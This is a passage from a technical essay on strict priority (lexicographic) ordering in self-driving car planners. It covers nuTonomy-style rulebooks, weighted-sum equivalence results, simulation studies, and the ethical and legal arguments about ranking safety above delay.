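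In a test with an unavoidable crash, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of the car, one in each lane, both moving towards it at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because swerving gave it more distance to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those that others caused, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road. A reader could easily approve "collisions at fault first" without noticing that, under this ranking, the car will crash at a higher speed to avoid being at fault, however large the difference in speed.

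At the time, nuTonomy's production code contained about 15 rules. The team estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen ordered groups. In the team's view, the order was open to discussion except for human safety's place at the top.

### A ranking of road users

Wang and colleagues (2020) applied lexicographic ordering to the people and objects that a car might hit. They used model predictive control, an optimisation method that replans at every step. According to Li and Okhrin, the controller ranks road users by priority, then optimises the trajectory to reduce collision risk in that order. It first minimises the risk to the highest-ranked road user, then reduces the risk to the next one without increasing the first risk, and so on down the list.

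*Prioritized Obstacle Avoidance in Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rasekhipour's thesis at the University of Waterloo, develops a closely related controller. It distinguishes obstacles that the car may drive over if necessary from those it must not cross, and ranks the second group by the injury or damage that a crash would cause. Each obstacle in the second group gives the controller a constraint, and when it can't meet them all, it gives up the lower-ranked ones first. Rasekhipour tested the controller in simulation with a detailed vehicle model and then on an automated test vehicle, to show that it could run in real time.

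Ranking road users is a much stronger commitment than ranking harm above delay. Suppose a pedestrian ranks above the occupant of a van. One manoeuvre gives each of them a 1% chance of being hit. Another gives the pedestrian a 0.99% chance and the occupant a 60% chance. A strict ranking selects the second because it is slightly safer for the pedestrian. Minimising total expected harm would favour the first unless the pedestrian's injury were at least 5,900 times as severe as the occupant's. Severity estimates already include the good reason for protecting pedestrians more, which is that a crash hurts them more. A strict ranking goes further by considering the occupant's safety only when the options are equally safe for the pedestrian.

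### Why delay almost never counts

The cyclist example shows the main problem with the order when harm and delay are the two objectives. A ranks above B, so the car spends an extra 28 seconds behind the cyclist to lower expected harm by 0.02. Under the weighted sum, the car would do that only if its designer accepted about 44 years of delay per serious injury averted. The lexicographic order has no such threshold. If B's harm were 1.0001 instead of 1.02, the car would still stay behind the cyclist, which amounts to nearly 9,000 years of delay per serious injury averted.

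Differences of this size are far smaller than the error in the estimates. If each trajectory's harm estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, B will look safer than A about 44% of the time. Even an error of that size would be very good, given how much the modelling choices matter. The planner would give up 28 seconds for a difference whose direction it gets wrong almost half the time, and its choice could flip between following and passing from one replanning cycle to the next. Some errors, such as a misjudged distance to the kerb, affect both estimates alike and partly cancel, so a real planner might do somewhat better.

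Lexicographic ordering uses delay only to choose between equally safe trajectories, and when harm is measured continuously, hardly any two are equally safe. For example, a planner might compare 1,000 candidates whose harm is spread evenly between 1 and 3, calculating harm to six decimal places. There are then two million possible values, and the chance that a second candidate shares the lowest one is about 1 in 2,000. At ten cycles a second, delay would determine the choice about once every three minutes, for a tenth of a second.

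Planners that search a continuous range of trajectories may never find two that tie for safest. If the set of feasible trajectories is convex and harm is a strictly convex function (shaped like a bowl without a flat bottom), only one trajectory can have the lowest harm, because a trajectory halfway between two equally safe ones would be safer than both.

Removing delay from such a planner would therefore hardly change how the car drives. Likewise, if expected harm is at the top of a rulebook with 200 strictly ranked rules, the other 199 have almost no influence on the car's driving. This also leads to the objection that a car that truly put safety first would never set off.

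### Rules that tie at zero

A defender of lexicographic ordering can reply that cars often comply fully with real driving rules, which makes these rules unlike expected harm. All trajectories that stay below the speed limit violate it by exactly zero, so they tie, and the planner compares them by the next rule. *A Lexicographic Search Method for Multi-Objective Motion Planning* (Shan and Englot, 2019) presents a method designed for such problems, in which the higher-ranked costs along a robot's path are "occasionally zero-valued" and lower-ranked costs break the ties.

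The clearance rule that Censi and colleagues used for overtaking a stationary vehicle shows how the zeros arise:

violation = max(0, C₀ − l)

Here l is the smallest sideways distance between the path and the vehicle, and C₀ is the distance that counts as enough. Any path that stays at least C₀ away scores zero.

Suppose the planner applies this rule to the cyclist, with C₀ set at 1.5 metres, and ranks it, instead of expected harm, above delay. If B leaves 2.0 metres of room, C 1.2 metres and D 0.7 metres, the violations are 0 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.8 for D. A also scores 0 because the car never passes. A and B tie, so the planner chooses B because it has less delay, and the car waits for a gap and passes wide. The reply works here, and most people would probably call the result sensible.

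Mifsud, Ciocca and Wieber (2021), in *Comfortable and Safe Decelerations for a Self-Driving Transit Bus*, also ranked conflicting goals, in this case different aspects of passenger comfort and safety. Their controller produced different braking profiles depending on the bus's speed and distance from obstacles, and they validated it in experiments. When the road ahead is clear, there are presumably many ways to slow down that are safe enough, so the controller can choose a comfortable one, but it has far fewer options close to an obstacle.

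But the ties depend on the threshold, which someone has to set. With C₀ at 1.5 metres, the planner treats a pass at 1.5 metres as no worse than one at 3 metres, even though the cyclist might swerve. It ranks a pass at 1.49 metres below staying behind the cyclist, whether for 40 seconds or 400. The order contains no exchange rate, but a designer who chooses C₀ makes much the same decision about how much extra safety to forgo so that the car can get on. Censi and colleagues suggest learning C₀ from data so that the car adapts to local driving culture, while the safety rules at the top stay fixed. In a city where drivers routinely pass close, the learned threshold would presumably be small.

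Ties also disappear when no available trajectory complies fully, so delay can affect the choice on wide, easy roads but not on narrow ones. Suppose a van has stopped in a narrow street, the rule against getting stuck ranks first, and the most room the car can leave while passing is 1.4 metres. Every way of passing breaks the clearance rule. The planner has to choose a trajectory with 1.400 metres of clearance over one with 1.399, even if the extra millimetre adds 20 seconds of manoeuvring.

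Expected harm is never zero for a moving car, so this solution doesn't work for it. A designer can replace expected harm with rules that the car can fully satisfy, or round it so that nearby values count as equal, which is closely related to using a tolerance band. Both approaches add a threshold, although the main attraction of lexicographic ordering was that it didn't need one.

### The axiom that strict priority gives up

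Decision theory has a precise account of how the lexicographic order departs from ordinary trade-offs. It starts from lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person's preferences among lotteries can be described by the expected value of a single utility number if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

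- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.
- **Continuity:** if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

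The lexicographic order satisfies the first three conditions but violates the fourth, continuity. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that anyone who keeps the first three but drops continuity still maximises expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers compared lexicographically, which a single score cannot replace in general.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a simple condition under which the list has exactly two entries. Its "Safety First" axiom introduces one infinitely bad outcome. A lottery with any chance of that outcome, however small, is worse than every lottery without it.

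Let p be a quick pass in which nobody can get hurt, q a slow but equally harmless trip behind the cyclist, and the infinitely bad outcome a serious injury. Under lexicographic ordering, the quick pass is better than following if it carries no risk of injury, but worse if the risk is even one in a trillion. Continuity requires a probability of injury at which the two options are equally good, and here there is none.

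Shakerinava and colleagues prove that preferences follow a two-part utility if they satisfy this axiom and the first three, are continuous among the safe outcomes, and don't rank all safe outcomes as equally good. A safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe one gets (−1, 0). An option's expected first entry is minus its probability of the unsafe outcome, so the safest option wins, and ordinary utility decides only between equally safe options. The model treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad, so a broken wrist counts the same as a death. Ranking options by expected harm first and expected delay second would distinguish them, and it still fits Hausner's more general theorem.

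They extend the result to Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential choices under uncertainty, and illustrate it with a four-step planning problem. Leaving certain states carries a 0.1 probability of an unsafe outcome, and other states give a reward. From one starting point, the best plan goes left because that is safer, even though it gives up the high reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so the best plan goes right for the higher reward.

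The second case works only because both risks are exactly equal, which a driving planner will hardly ever find. If the risk on the right were higher by one part in a billion, the best plan would go left, whatever the reward.

Shakerinava and colleagues show that even without continuity, under a mild condition on discounting, a finite problem of this kind always has a best plan that involves no randomness and is best from every starting state. Neither property is guaranteed when the designer instead caps the average amount of harm, which is similar to what Li and Okhrin do in training. If the cyclist example had a cap of 1.5 on average harm, the car would minimize delay by choosing at random between B, about 76% of the time, and D, the other 24%, for an average delay of 9.6 seconds. Nearly one cyclist in four would get a close pass because of a random choice that a lexicographic planner never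 has a reason to make.

The researchers consider lexicographic ordering appropriate only where objectives cannot be traded off, and they add that such cases may be less common in practice. The choice between A and B does not seem to be one of them, since most people who saw the figures, cyclists included, would probably let the car pass.

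## Whether large weights can reproduce a lexicographic order

Strict priority takes a lot of computation, because sequential solving needs one optimisation per objective in every replanning cycle. Engineers who want it often use a weighted sum with a very large weight on safety instead. Gerdes and Thornton warned that such weights can make the optimisation numerically unstable. Even with exact arithmetic, a large weight might not give the same answer as a lexicographic order. That depends on whether the score has to rank every conceivable pair of options or only find the best one available, and on how the objectives behave near the safest trajectory.

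### No single score ranks every pair

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no function assigning one real number to each option can represent the lexicographic order on all pairs of real numbers (h, d), where h is harm and d is delay. This rules out weighted sums and also nonlinear formulas, such as those that square the harm.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there were a score u(h, d) that was always lower for the better of two options.

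1. Take any harm h and compare a delay of 1 second with a delay of 2 seconds. The shorter delay is better, so u(h, 1) < u(h, 2), and there is an interval of numbers between the two scores.
2. Take a larger harm h′. Every option with harm h ranks above every option with harm h′, so u(h, 2) < u(h′, 1). The whole interval for h therefore lies below the interval for h′, and the two do not overlap.
3. Every interval contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Pick one fraction from each interval. Since no two intervals overlap, each harm gets a different fraction.
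4. Fractions can all go on one endless numbered list, but the real numbers cannot. There are too few fractions for every harm to have its own, so the score u cannot exist.

The argument that no single score can reproduce the order works only if harm has uncountably many levels, meaning too many to put in a numbered list, even an infinite one. Shi, Wang and Zhang show in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* that a single score exists if and only if at most one objective has uncountably many levels and that objective, if there is one, ranks last. An exact score is therefore possible when a planner ranks harm above delay and rounds harm into intervals, even if delay varies continuously.

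A computer stores each quantity with a fixed number of digits, so Debreu's theorem does not strictly apply to a planner, but counting leads to a similar result. Two 64-bit numbers, one for harm and one for delay, can form 2¹²⁸ different pairs, while a single 64-bit score has at most 2⁶⁴ values, so many different pairs must get the same score. Software that works from a list of trajectories can avoid this problem by comparing harms first and delays second.

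### Where a finite weight is enough

A planner doesn't have to rank every conceivable pair. It only has to find the best of the trajectories it has, and for a finite list there is always a weight that picks the same one as the lexicographic order. In the cyclist example, this is any weight above 1,400. The threshold is the largest ratio of time saved to harm added among the alternatives to A:

| Alternative to A | Time saved | Harm added | Ratio |
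|---|---|---|---|
| B | 28 | 0.02 | 1,400 |
| C | 30 | 0.60 | 50 |
| D | 38 | 2.00 | 19 |

Above 1,400, the weighted sum also ranks B, C and D in lexicographic order, since the largest ratio among those three is only 5.7.

The threshold depends on the list, however. If B's harm were 1.0001 instead of 1.02, the threshold would be 280,000. A designer who must fix the weight in advance needs one that works for every list, so it must exceed the largest possible difference in delay divided by the smallest possible difference in harm. With delays of up to two minutes and harm calculated to six decimal places, that threshold is 120 million.

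Sherali (1982), in *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs*, proved that equivalent weights also exist for linear programs, described the full set of them and gave two ways to construct them. A linear program has linear objectives and a feasible set enclosed by flat boundaries. This set usually contains infinitely many plans, but it has only finitely many corners, and at least one corner is always a best plan. The largest ratio among the corners therefore gives a threshold, as it does for the four trajectories.

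Sherali and Soyster (1983), in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming*, found that finite weights can reproduce a lexicographic order for discrete sets with linear objectives, but they also gave examples of other problems where no finite weights can.

A smooth curve is enough to produce such a case. Suppose the car can adjust its trajectory by an amount x between 0 and 1, with a harm of 1 + x² and a delay of 40 − 10x. The lexicographic order picks x = 0, where harm is lowest. The weighted sum is

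w(1 + x²) + 40 − 10x

Its slope, 2wx − 10, is zero at x = 5/w, so the planner chooses that value at every weight above 5. With w = 1,000, x is 0.005. A larger weight brings x closer to zero, but no finite weight makes it zero. The time saved per unit of extra harm is 10x/x², or 10/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks, so no finite weight exceeds it for every positive x.

The error is tiny in this case. At w = 1,000, the car accepts 0.000025 more harm to save 0.05 seconds. But the error arises under ordinary conditions. A smooth harm curve is flat at its lowest point, so a small enough step away from the safest trajectory adds almost no harm. If such a step saves time, a car that minimizes a weighted sum will take it at any finite weight. The exception is when the safest trajectory lies at the limit of what the car can do and harm is already rising there.

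### The condition for an exact weight

In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (model predictive control), Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) worked out which weights reproduce a lexicographic order in convex problems. They work at Torc Robotics, an independent subsidiary of Daimler Truck. They tested a research prototype only in simulation and state that their findings do not describe any production system.

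Let h* and d* be the harm and delay of the lexicographic optimum. A weight w reproduces it if and only if every feasible trajectory x satisfies

w·(h(x) − h*) + (d(x) − d*) ≥ 0

This restates that no trajectory has a lower score, but it also has a geometric meaning. The weight sets the slope of a straight line on the graph of harm against delay. The weight works if a line with that slope "supports" the attainable set at the lexicographic point, meaning that it touches the set there and the whole set lies on one side of it.

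In the cyclist example, A is at a corner, so the ruler can touch it at many tilts, and every weight above 1,400 works. The smooth curve is vertical at the lexicographic point, so only a vertical ruler would touch the set there and nowhere else, which corresponds to an infinite weight.

When each of several ranked rules has its own weight, the sets of weights that reproduce the lexicographic optimum form a region instead of a range. This region has flat sides when the constraints and penalties are linear. The researchers choose the set of weights farthest from all the sides, so that it still works if the calculation is slightly off. But the calculation starts from the lexicographic optimum, so engineers must run the sequential method first. The approach therefore saves time only if the same weights keep working afterwards.

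### Linear and squared penalties

Whether any finite weight works often depends on how the planner penalises a broken rule. Take the rule that the car must leave a cyclist 1.5 metres of room. Let v be the shortfall in metres, and suppose that each metre of shortfall saves λ seconds. With a linear penalty, the part of the score that depends on v is

w·v − λ·v = (w − λ)·v

If w is larger than λ, the score rises as soon as v rises above 0, so it is lowest at exactly v = 0. For example, if λ is 6, weights of 7 and 7,000 both give the cyclist the full 1.5 metres.

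With a squared penalty, the same part of the score is

w·v² − λ·v

Its slope is 2wv − λ, which is zero at

v = λ / (2w)

With a squared penalty and λ = 6, a weight of 60 leaves the car 5 centimetres short and a weight of 600 leaves it half a centimetre short. No finite weight removes the shortfall completely, because the penalty's slope starts at zero and the first millimetre adds almost nothing to the penalty. A linear penalty, by contrast, rises at the rate w as soon as the car breaks the rule.

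The number λ, called a multiplier, measures how fast the secondary objective would improve if the rule were relaxed slightly. When λ is zero, keeping the rule adds no time, and both penalties give v = 0. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove the general result for rules that the lexicographic optimum satisfies with no margin. If the limiting multiplier (the value it approaches as the weight grows) is not zero, no finite weight on a squared penalty reproduces that optimum. Near the optimum, the violation is λ/(2w) plus terms that shrink faster as w grows.

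Squared penalties are popular because smooth functions are easier to optimise. An earlier planner from the same research group used them with widely separated weights. By this theorem, it could not match strict priority exactly whenever a rule was restricting the car. In the new simulations, switching from linear to squared penalties increased violations of the comfort rules, but the team found no statistically distinguishable difference in safety. This is plausible because a shortfall of half a centimetre is smaller than the car's measurement error.

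With linear penalties, the most important rule need not have the largest weight. One of the team's worked examples chooses two numbers, z₁ and z₂, each between 0 and 10. The first rule is z₁ + z₂ ≤ 8, the second is z₁ ≤ 3, and the performance cost, −2z₁ − z₂, falls as either number rises. The lexicographic optimum is (3, 5), which is exactly at the limit of both rules. Any two weights above 1 reproduce it, so the second rule could have a hundred times the weight of the first. Both rules can be satisfied at once, so each weight only has to outweigh the gain in performance from breaking its rule. If the rules conflicted, the first would also need enough weight to outweigh the second.

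### Exact weights in simulated traffic

The team tested these results in nuPlan, a driving simulator that uses recorded traffic scenarios. The planner could act on 13 of the rulebook's 25 rules, in three tiers for safety, traffic law and comfort. Engineers usually give such tiers widely separated weights, and the team's defaults were 1,000, 100 and 10. A car's steering makes the full planning problem non-convex, so the planner replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation around its current plan. The theorem applies only to that approximation.

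The researchers took one moment from driving logs not used in the main tests for each of 14 scenario classes, such as changing lanes or starting a left turn. They solved the planning problem at each moment sequentially, then looked for weights that would have given the same plan. They found such weights in eleven classes. In nine of these, the weights they chose for the three tiers were nearly equal, with ratios of 1:1:1 or about 2:1:1. The other two had ratios of 168:1:1 and 1503:1:1, which are more extreme than the usual separation.

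The near-equal weights are weaker evidence against 100:10:1 than they appear. In the three classes with a ratio of 1:1:1, each tier had a weight of 50 million, the middle of the range the researchers allowed (1 to 100 million). The region of exact weights was so large that their method returned its centre, and quite different ratios might also have worked.

The clearest fault in the default weights was that they were too small. The team also checked them in the sixteen scenario classes of its main comparison and found them inside the exact region in only one. In two others, the comfort tier needed a weight of at least about 89, but its default was 10. Multiplying all three default weights by ten would satisfy that bound without changing their ratio.

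An exact weight also doesn't stay exact for long. The researchers sampled each episode every 2.5 seconds and found that a single weight could reproduce the sequential solution for a median of one sampling interval. No class had a weight that worked at every one of its sampled moments, and a weight calculated for one moment was valid at another in only 85 of 219 comparisons. They then resampled one episode, in which the car followed a slow vehicle, every tenth of a second. Only 9 of 82 weights were still exact in the next replanning cycle, and none lasted longer than 0.3 seconds.

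The exact weights change because they depend on which rules are limiting the car at that moment. In the resampled episode, that set of rules changed between 140 of 143 consecutive samples. The cyclist example has the same problem, because the threshold of 1,400 comes from the differences between A and B, and both differences change as the cyclist moves and oncoming cars go by.

The researchers therefore suggest solving the weighted sum first and switching to sequential solving when the weight no longer seems to reproduce the lexicographic order. Checking this exactly would require the sequential solution, so their monitor instead checks whether the new plan satisfies the same tiers as the plan they had when they calculated the weight. Overall, it caught 55% of the cases in which the weight had failed, including all 16 in one lane-changing class but none of the 16 in the slow-vehicle class.

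The weighted sum took a median of 1.14 seconds per cycle, compared with 10.85 seconds for sequential solving and 6.10 seconds for the monitored combination. All three are far too slow for a car that replans ten times a second, though the team had not optimised the code. The combination fell back on sequential solving in 35% of cycles, above the 20% limit the team had set beforehand.

The calculated weights brought the planner closer to strict priority. Of the episodes in which the car broke a traffic-law rule, 46% matched an episode under sequential solving, compared with 23% under the default weights. But the calculated weights did not clearly improve the driving. In a tier-by-tier comparison with the default weights, they did better in five classes, tied in two and did worse in four.

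The monitored combination did better than sequential solving, with nine wins, one tie and one loss. Hajieghrary and colleagues call this result exploratory because it was one of three comparisons and did not pass the stricter test that multiple comparisons require. They suggest that sequential solving is greedy because it finds the best plan for only the next three seconds, and a series of such plans may not produce the best drive. If they are right, a planner that reproduces the lexicographic optimum in every cycle may still break important rules more than necessary over the whole trip.

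### Weights that decay during the solve

Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, which they revised in 2026, change the weights while the optimiser is running. Their team at ETH Zürich includes Emilio Frazzoli, one of the researchers who introduced rulebooks. The method minimises

r₀ + r₁/λ(k) + r₂/λ(k)² + …

where r₀ is the violation of the most important rule, r₁ that of the next, and so on. Here λ(k) is not a multiplier but a number that grows with each step k of the optimiser, so the lower-ranked rules count for less and less.

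For any two trajectories with different violations, there is a step after which this score ranks them in lexicographic order. This is consistent with Debreu's theorem because the step depends on the pair, and in general no single step is late enough for all pairs. Other researchers have used infinitesimal weights, which are smaller than every positive real number. Penlington and colleagues note that the computing burden and numerical problems have limited their use.

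The team keeps every rule in the score mainly because sequential solving can get stuck. Many optimisers improve a plan in small steps and stop when no small step helps. Suppose the rule about 1.5 metres of room ranks above delay, and the optimiser starts with a plan to stay behind the cyclist. This plan doesn't violate the rule, so the first stage ends there.

The second stage tries to reduce delay without breaking the rule. A small step towards passing either brings the car too close to the cyclist or, if the car moves out into the other lane first, doesn't save any time yet. The optimiser may therefore never find B, even though passing wide also satisfies the rule and saves 28 seconds. A planner that chooses from a list of complete trajectories avoids this problem because it compares A and B directly.

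Lexicographic Descent has no stronger theoretical guarantee than sequential solving. Under assumptions that include smooth rules, the team proves that the method approaches the stationary points of the top rule, where no small change reduces that rule's violation to a first approximation. There can be many such points, and which one the method reaches depends on how quickly the weights decay.

A small test problem illustrates this. The optimiser chooses two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, to minimise these two rules in order:

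r₀ = (x₂² − 1)²

r₁ = (x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − 2)²

Points along two valleys, at x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1, fully satisfy the first rule, and a ridge separates the valleys. The second rule makes (1, 1) the lexicographic optimum. While the second rule's weight is above about 0.3013, the combined score has a single minimum, in the valley at x₂ = 1. Below that weight, a second minimum appears in the valley at x₂ = −1, and an optimiser still on that side of the ridge can get stuck there.

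The researchers ran three schedules from 10,000 random starting points:

| Schedule λ(k) | Step at which the wrong low point appears | Runs that reached the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1ᵏ | 13 | 2.5% |
| 1 + 0.1k | 24 | 73.5% |
| (k + 1)^(1/4) | 121 | 100% |

In the fastest schedule, the weights on the second rule add up to only 10, however long the optimiser runs. This limits how far that rule can move the solution in directions where the first rule has no slope. The team calculated from this limit that 42% of the starting points could not lead to a solution that took proper account of both rules. None of those points did, but nearly all the others failed too. The weights in the slower schedules add up to infinity, so those schedules have no such limit. Slow decay won't always work, though, because in another problem the first low point might be in the wrong valley, and the optimiser would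 then follow it there.

### The driving comparison

Penlington and colleagues also compared their method with sequential solving on 150 recorded scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In the simulation, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and did not react to the car. The rulebook had five rules, in this order: avoid collisions and keep clear of others, stay on the correct carriageway, obey the speed limit, arrive on time, and keep to the lane. Both methods planned four seconds ahead and used 480 optimiser steps in each replanning cycle.

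The methods tied in 117 of the 150 scenarios. On average, Lexicographic Descent violated all five rules less than sequential solving did, but the violations under sequential solving came from a few scenarios. In two of them, the sequential planner got stuck while optimising the carriageway rule, and the vehicle drove off the road and stopped. Later stages could not correct this because they had to preserve the result for the carriageway rule.

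The team then built a harder scenario. Traffic has stopped in the car's lane and in the lane to its right, and another vehicle cuts in from the left and brakes. The car can stop behind the queue or move into the free left lane. Moving left breaks the lane rule but reduces the arrival violation. Arrival ranks higher, so changing lanes is the better choice if the car can do it safely. The team tested 15 variants, combining five starting positions with three starting speeds. Both methods started each cycle from an empty plan, whereas in the 150 ordinary scenarios they had started from the previous plan, as planners normally do.

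Lexicographic Descent changed lanes in 14 of the 15 variants and gave the lexicographically better result in 13. In one of the other two, it exceeded the speed limit by 1.15 m/s for 0.2 seconds, and in the other it ended up on the shoulder when the vehicle cutting in pushed it aside. Sequential solving stayed behind the queue in all 15, which fits the explanation that it gets stuck.

These comparisons were not strictly lexicographic, because the team treated two results as equal on a rule if they differed by no more than 0.001. The 117 ties depend on that tolerance. Hajieghrary and colleagues also allowed a tolerance at each priority level when they counted wins. Without a tolerance, a negligible difference on the collision rule could have decided a comparison regardless of arrival or lane keeping.

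The averages for the 15 cut-in variants also favour sequential solving on the most important rule. The average collision-rule violation was 0.0038 for Lexicographic Descent, about 68 times the 0.000056 for sequential solving. The difference is larger than the 0.001 tolerance, so anyone who ranked the two methods by these averages would prefer sequential solving. This is consistent with Lexicographic Descent's 13 wins, because a win counts the same whatever its size, while a few bad runs can dominate an average. If the tolerance applied to each variant's average violation, the two variants that Lexicographic Descent did not win must account for at least three-quarters of its total collision-rule violation.

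The weights may explain part of this. In the driving tests, the schedule was λ(k) = (k + 1)^(1/8), which reaches only about 2.16 after 480 steps. The collision rule then has about twice the weight of the carriageway rule, ten times that of the arrival rule and 22 times that of the lane rule. When the optimiser stopped, it was still minimising an ordinary weighted sum with moderate weights, in which an earlier arrival can outweigh a slightly higher risk of collision. These weights probably also helped it find the free lane, since the arrival rule still had enough influence to move the car out of the queue.

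## The moral case for putting safety first, and the problem of risk

Engineers work hard to reproduce strict priority, even though it keeps the car behind the cyclist for a tiny gain in safety. Whether the car should wait is a moral question, and philosophers were debating priority rules like this long before anyone put one into a car.

### The argument for priority

The argument for ranking harm above delay, whatever the amounts, has three premises:

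1. Serious injury and lost time differ in kind. No number of short delays, spread over any number of people, is as bad as one serious injury.
2. When a car overtakes a cyclist, the cyclist bears the risk and the passenger gains the time.
3. If avoiding an injury matters more than saving any amount of time, so does avoiding a risk of that injury, however small.

Together they imply a lexicographic order with expected harm first.

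Many people accept something like the first premise in other settings. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith describes a choice between killing one innocent person and giving some number of others a mild, short headache. Some people would choose the headaches whatever the number, and the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called the principle behind this "obviously true". One reason to agree with her is that no one person suffers all the headaches. If every car passes wide (B) instead of following (A), passengers together save about 44 years for each additional serious injury, but no single passenger saves more than 28 seconds. The weighted sum gives these small savings the same value as 44 years saved by one person.

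Losses don't divide neatly into two kinds, which is a problem for strict priority. A missed train, a lost day's work and a week at home with a sprained wrist all fall between a half-minute delay and a serious injury. Strict priority requires a line somewhere on this scale, and the losses just above the line will hardly differ from those just below it.

The second premise fits the example well. If the car hits the cyclist, nearly all the harm falls on someone who gets none of the saved time. But the premise only supports putting other people's safety ahead of the passenger's time, which is a narrower rule than the one in the conclusion. A passenger who is alone on an empty road and wants to go faster mostly endangers themselves, and many people would leave that choice to the passenger. Yet planners usually add the passenger's own risk to everyone else's when they calculate expected harm.

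### Rawls's model

John Rawls introduced the term "lexical priority" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He ranked equal basic liberties above economic gains, so a society may not, for example, give up freedom of speech in return for faster growth. The economic principle applies only once the society has satisfied the principle of liberty.

Rawls thought this kind of ordering plausible only when the higher principle makes limited, definite demands that a society can meet. If the first principle were to maximize total happiness, the principles below it would never apply, because there would always be a little more happiness to gain. According to *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018), Rawls regarded lexical priorities as only a "useful approximation" for his theory.

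Minimising expected harm fails Rawls's condition for the same reason that maximising happiness does, but a fixed clearance rule meets it. Rawls's model therefore gives much more support to ranking definite safety rules above delay than to ranking expected harm above delay.

### What official texts put first

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the federal transport minister appointed, came closest to giving safety general priority. The second of its twenty rules puts the protection of people ahead of all other considerations of usefulness, which on a natural reading include convenience as well as property.

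The same rule allows automated vehicles to be licensed only if they cause less harm than human drivers, a condition the Commission calls a positive balance of risks. Under the third rule, risks that engineers cannot remove are no obstacle as long as this balance is positive. The Commission compared automated driving with human driving, not with staying at home, so it assumed that people will travel by road.

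Its seventh rule covers dangerous situations that have become unavoidable. Human life then comes first among the interests that the law protects, and the vehicle must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. iMOVE Australia, a transport research organisation, summarises this confusingly as "Damage to property must take precedence over personal injury", meaning that the car should damage property rather than injure a person.

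German legislators adopted the narrower priority. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), sets technical requirements for vehicles with autonomous driving functions. The wording that parliament adopted in 2021 requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the vehicle cannot avoid harming one protected interest or another, the system must consider how important each is and give human life the highest priority. If lives are at stake either way, it must not weight them by personal characteristics. Section 1e therefore ranks life over property but not over convenience, because the priority applies only when the car cannot avoid harming something, which is not the case when it has merely caught up with a cyclist.

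The European Commission's expert group relied less on ranking. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) begin their recommendations with reducing physical harm to people, but they recommend no strict order of life over property or convenience. They also don't recommend a list of what to hit first in a dilemma. They want these vehicles to adapt their behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, so that vulnerable road users get the same protection as everyone else. They consider a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash ethical if it results from the way the car distributes risk in all its driving, with the aim of improving safety and treating groups of road users equally.

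Only the German Ethics Commission's second rule, taken literally, would keep the car behind the cyclist. The statutory priority does not apply here, because it covers only cases where some harm is unavoidable. Under the European recommendations, the focus would be on how much of the risk the cyclist bears.

### From injuries to risks of injury

Most philosophical criticism of lexical priority concerns the third premise, which extends the priority from injuries to risks of injury. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the problem for theories that absolutely forbid some kinds of action. (This is Michael Smith, a different philosopher.) In their example, a skier is about to cause several deaths, and the only way to save the victims is to kill the skier. Suppose that killing the skier is absolutely wrong if the skier doesn't realise the danger, but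 permissible if the skier intends the deaths. A rescuer who can't tell which is true needs to know how sure they must be that the skier intends the deaths before killing is permissible, and the absolute rule doesn't specify this.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory that gives one consideration lexical priority over another. Such a theory gives a clear verdict when the agent knows for certain what an act will do. When there is only some probability p that the act will cause the more serious harm, Huemer finds three possible positions, and all of them have awkward results for the cyclist example:

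| When safety takes priority | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Whenever p is above 0 | Stays behind the cyclist, or takes something safer still if it can |
| Only when p is 1 | May pass at once and close if the delay is long enough, since injury is never certain |
| When p is above a threshold t, say 2 in a million | Rules out the close pass (D) and weighs harm against delay for the other three |

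The lexicographic order over expected harm corresponds to the first row. Huemer considers this position absurdly demanding because nearly every action risks doing the forbidden thing. Someone who believes that breaking a promise is always wrong could never act, since any action might break a promise they have forgotten. The same reasoning appears to forbid every car journey.

A lexicographic order compares the available options, so it never forbids all of them. Lee-Stronach makes this point in the thesis *Morality Under Risk*, which defends such orders and was also the basis of an article, *Moral priorities under risk* (2017). The main example is a public official deciding whether to raise the speed limit for autonomous vehicles. A higher limit would please passengers but might kill pedestrians, and the official believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction can justify a pedestrian's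 death.

Suppose an official is choosing between the present speed limit and a higher one, and there is a 5% chance that pedestrians will be careless. If they are, the loss of safety is 1,000 units under the higher limit and 2 under the present one. A model that assigns infinite badness to any death cannot rank these options, because 5% of infinity is still infinity. With finite numbers, the expected losses are 50 and 0.1, so a lexicographic order that puts safety first favours the present limit. Lee-Stronach concludes that some criticism of lexical priority is really criticism of representing it with infinities.

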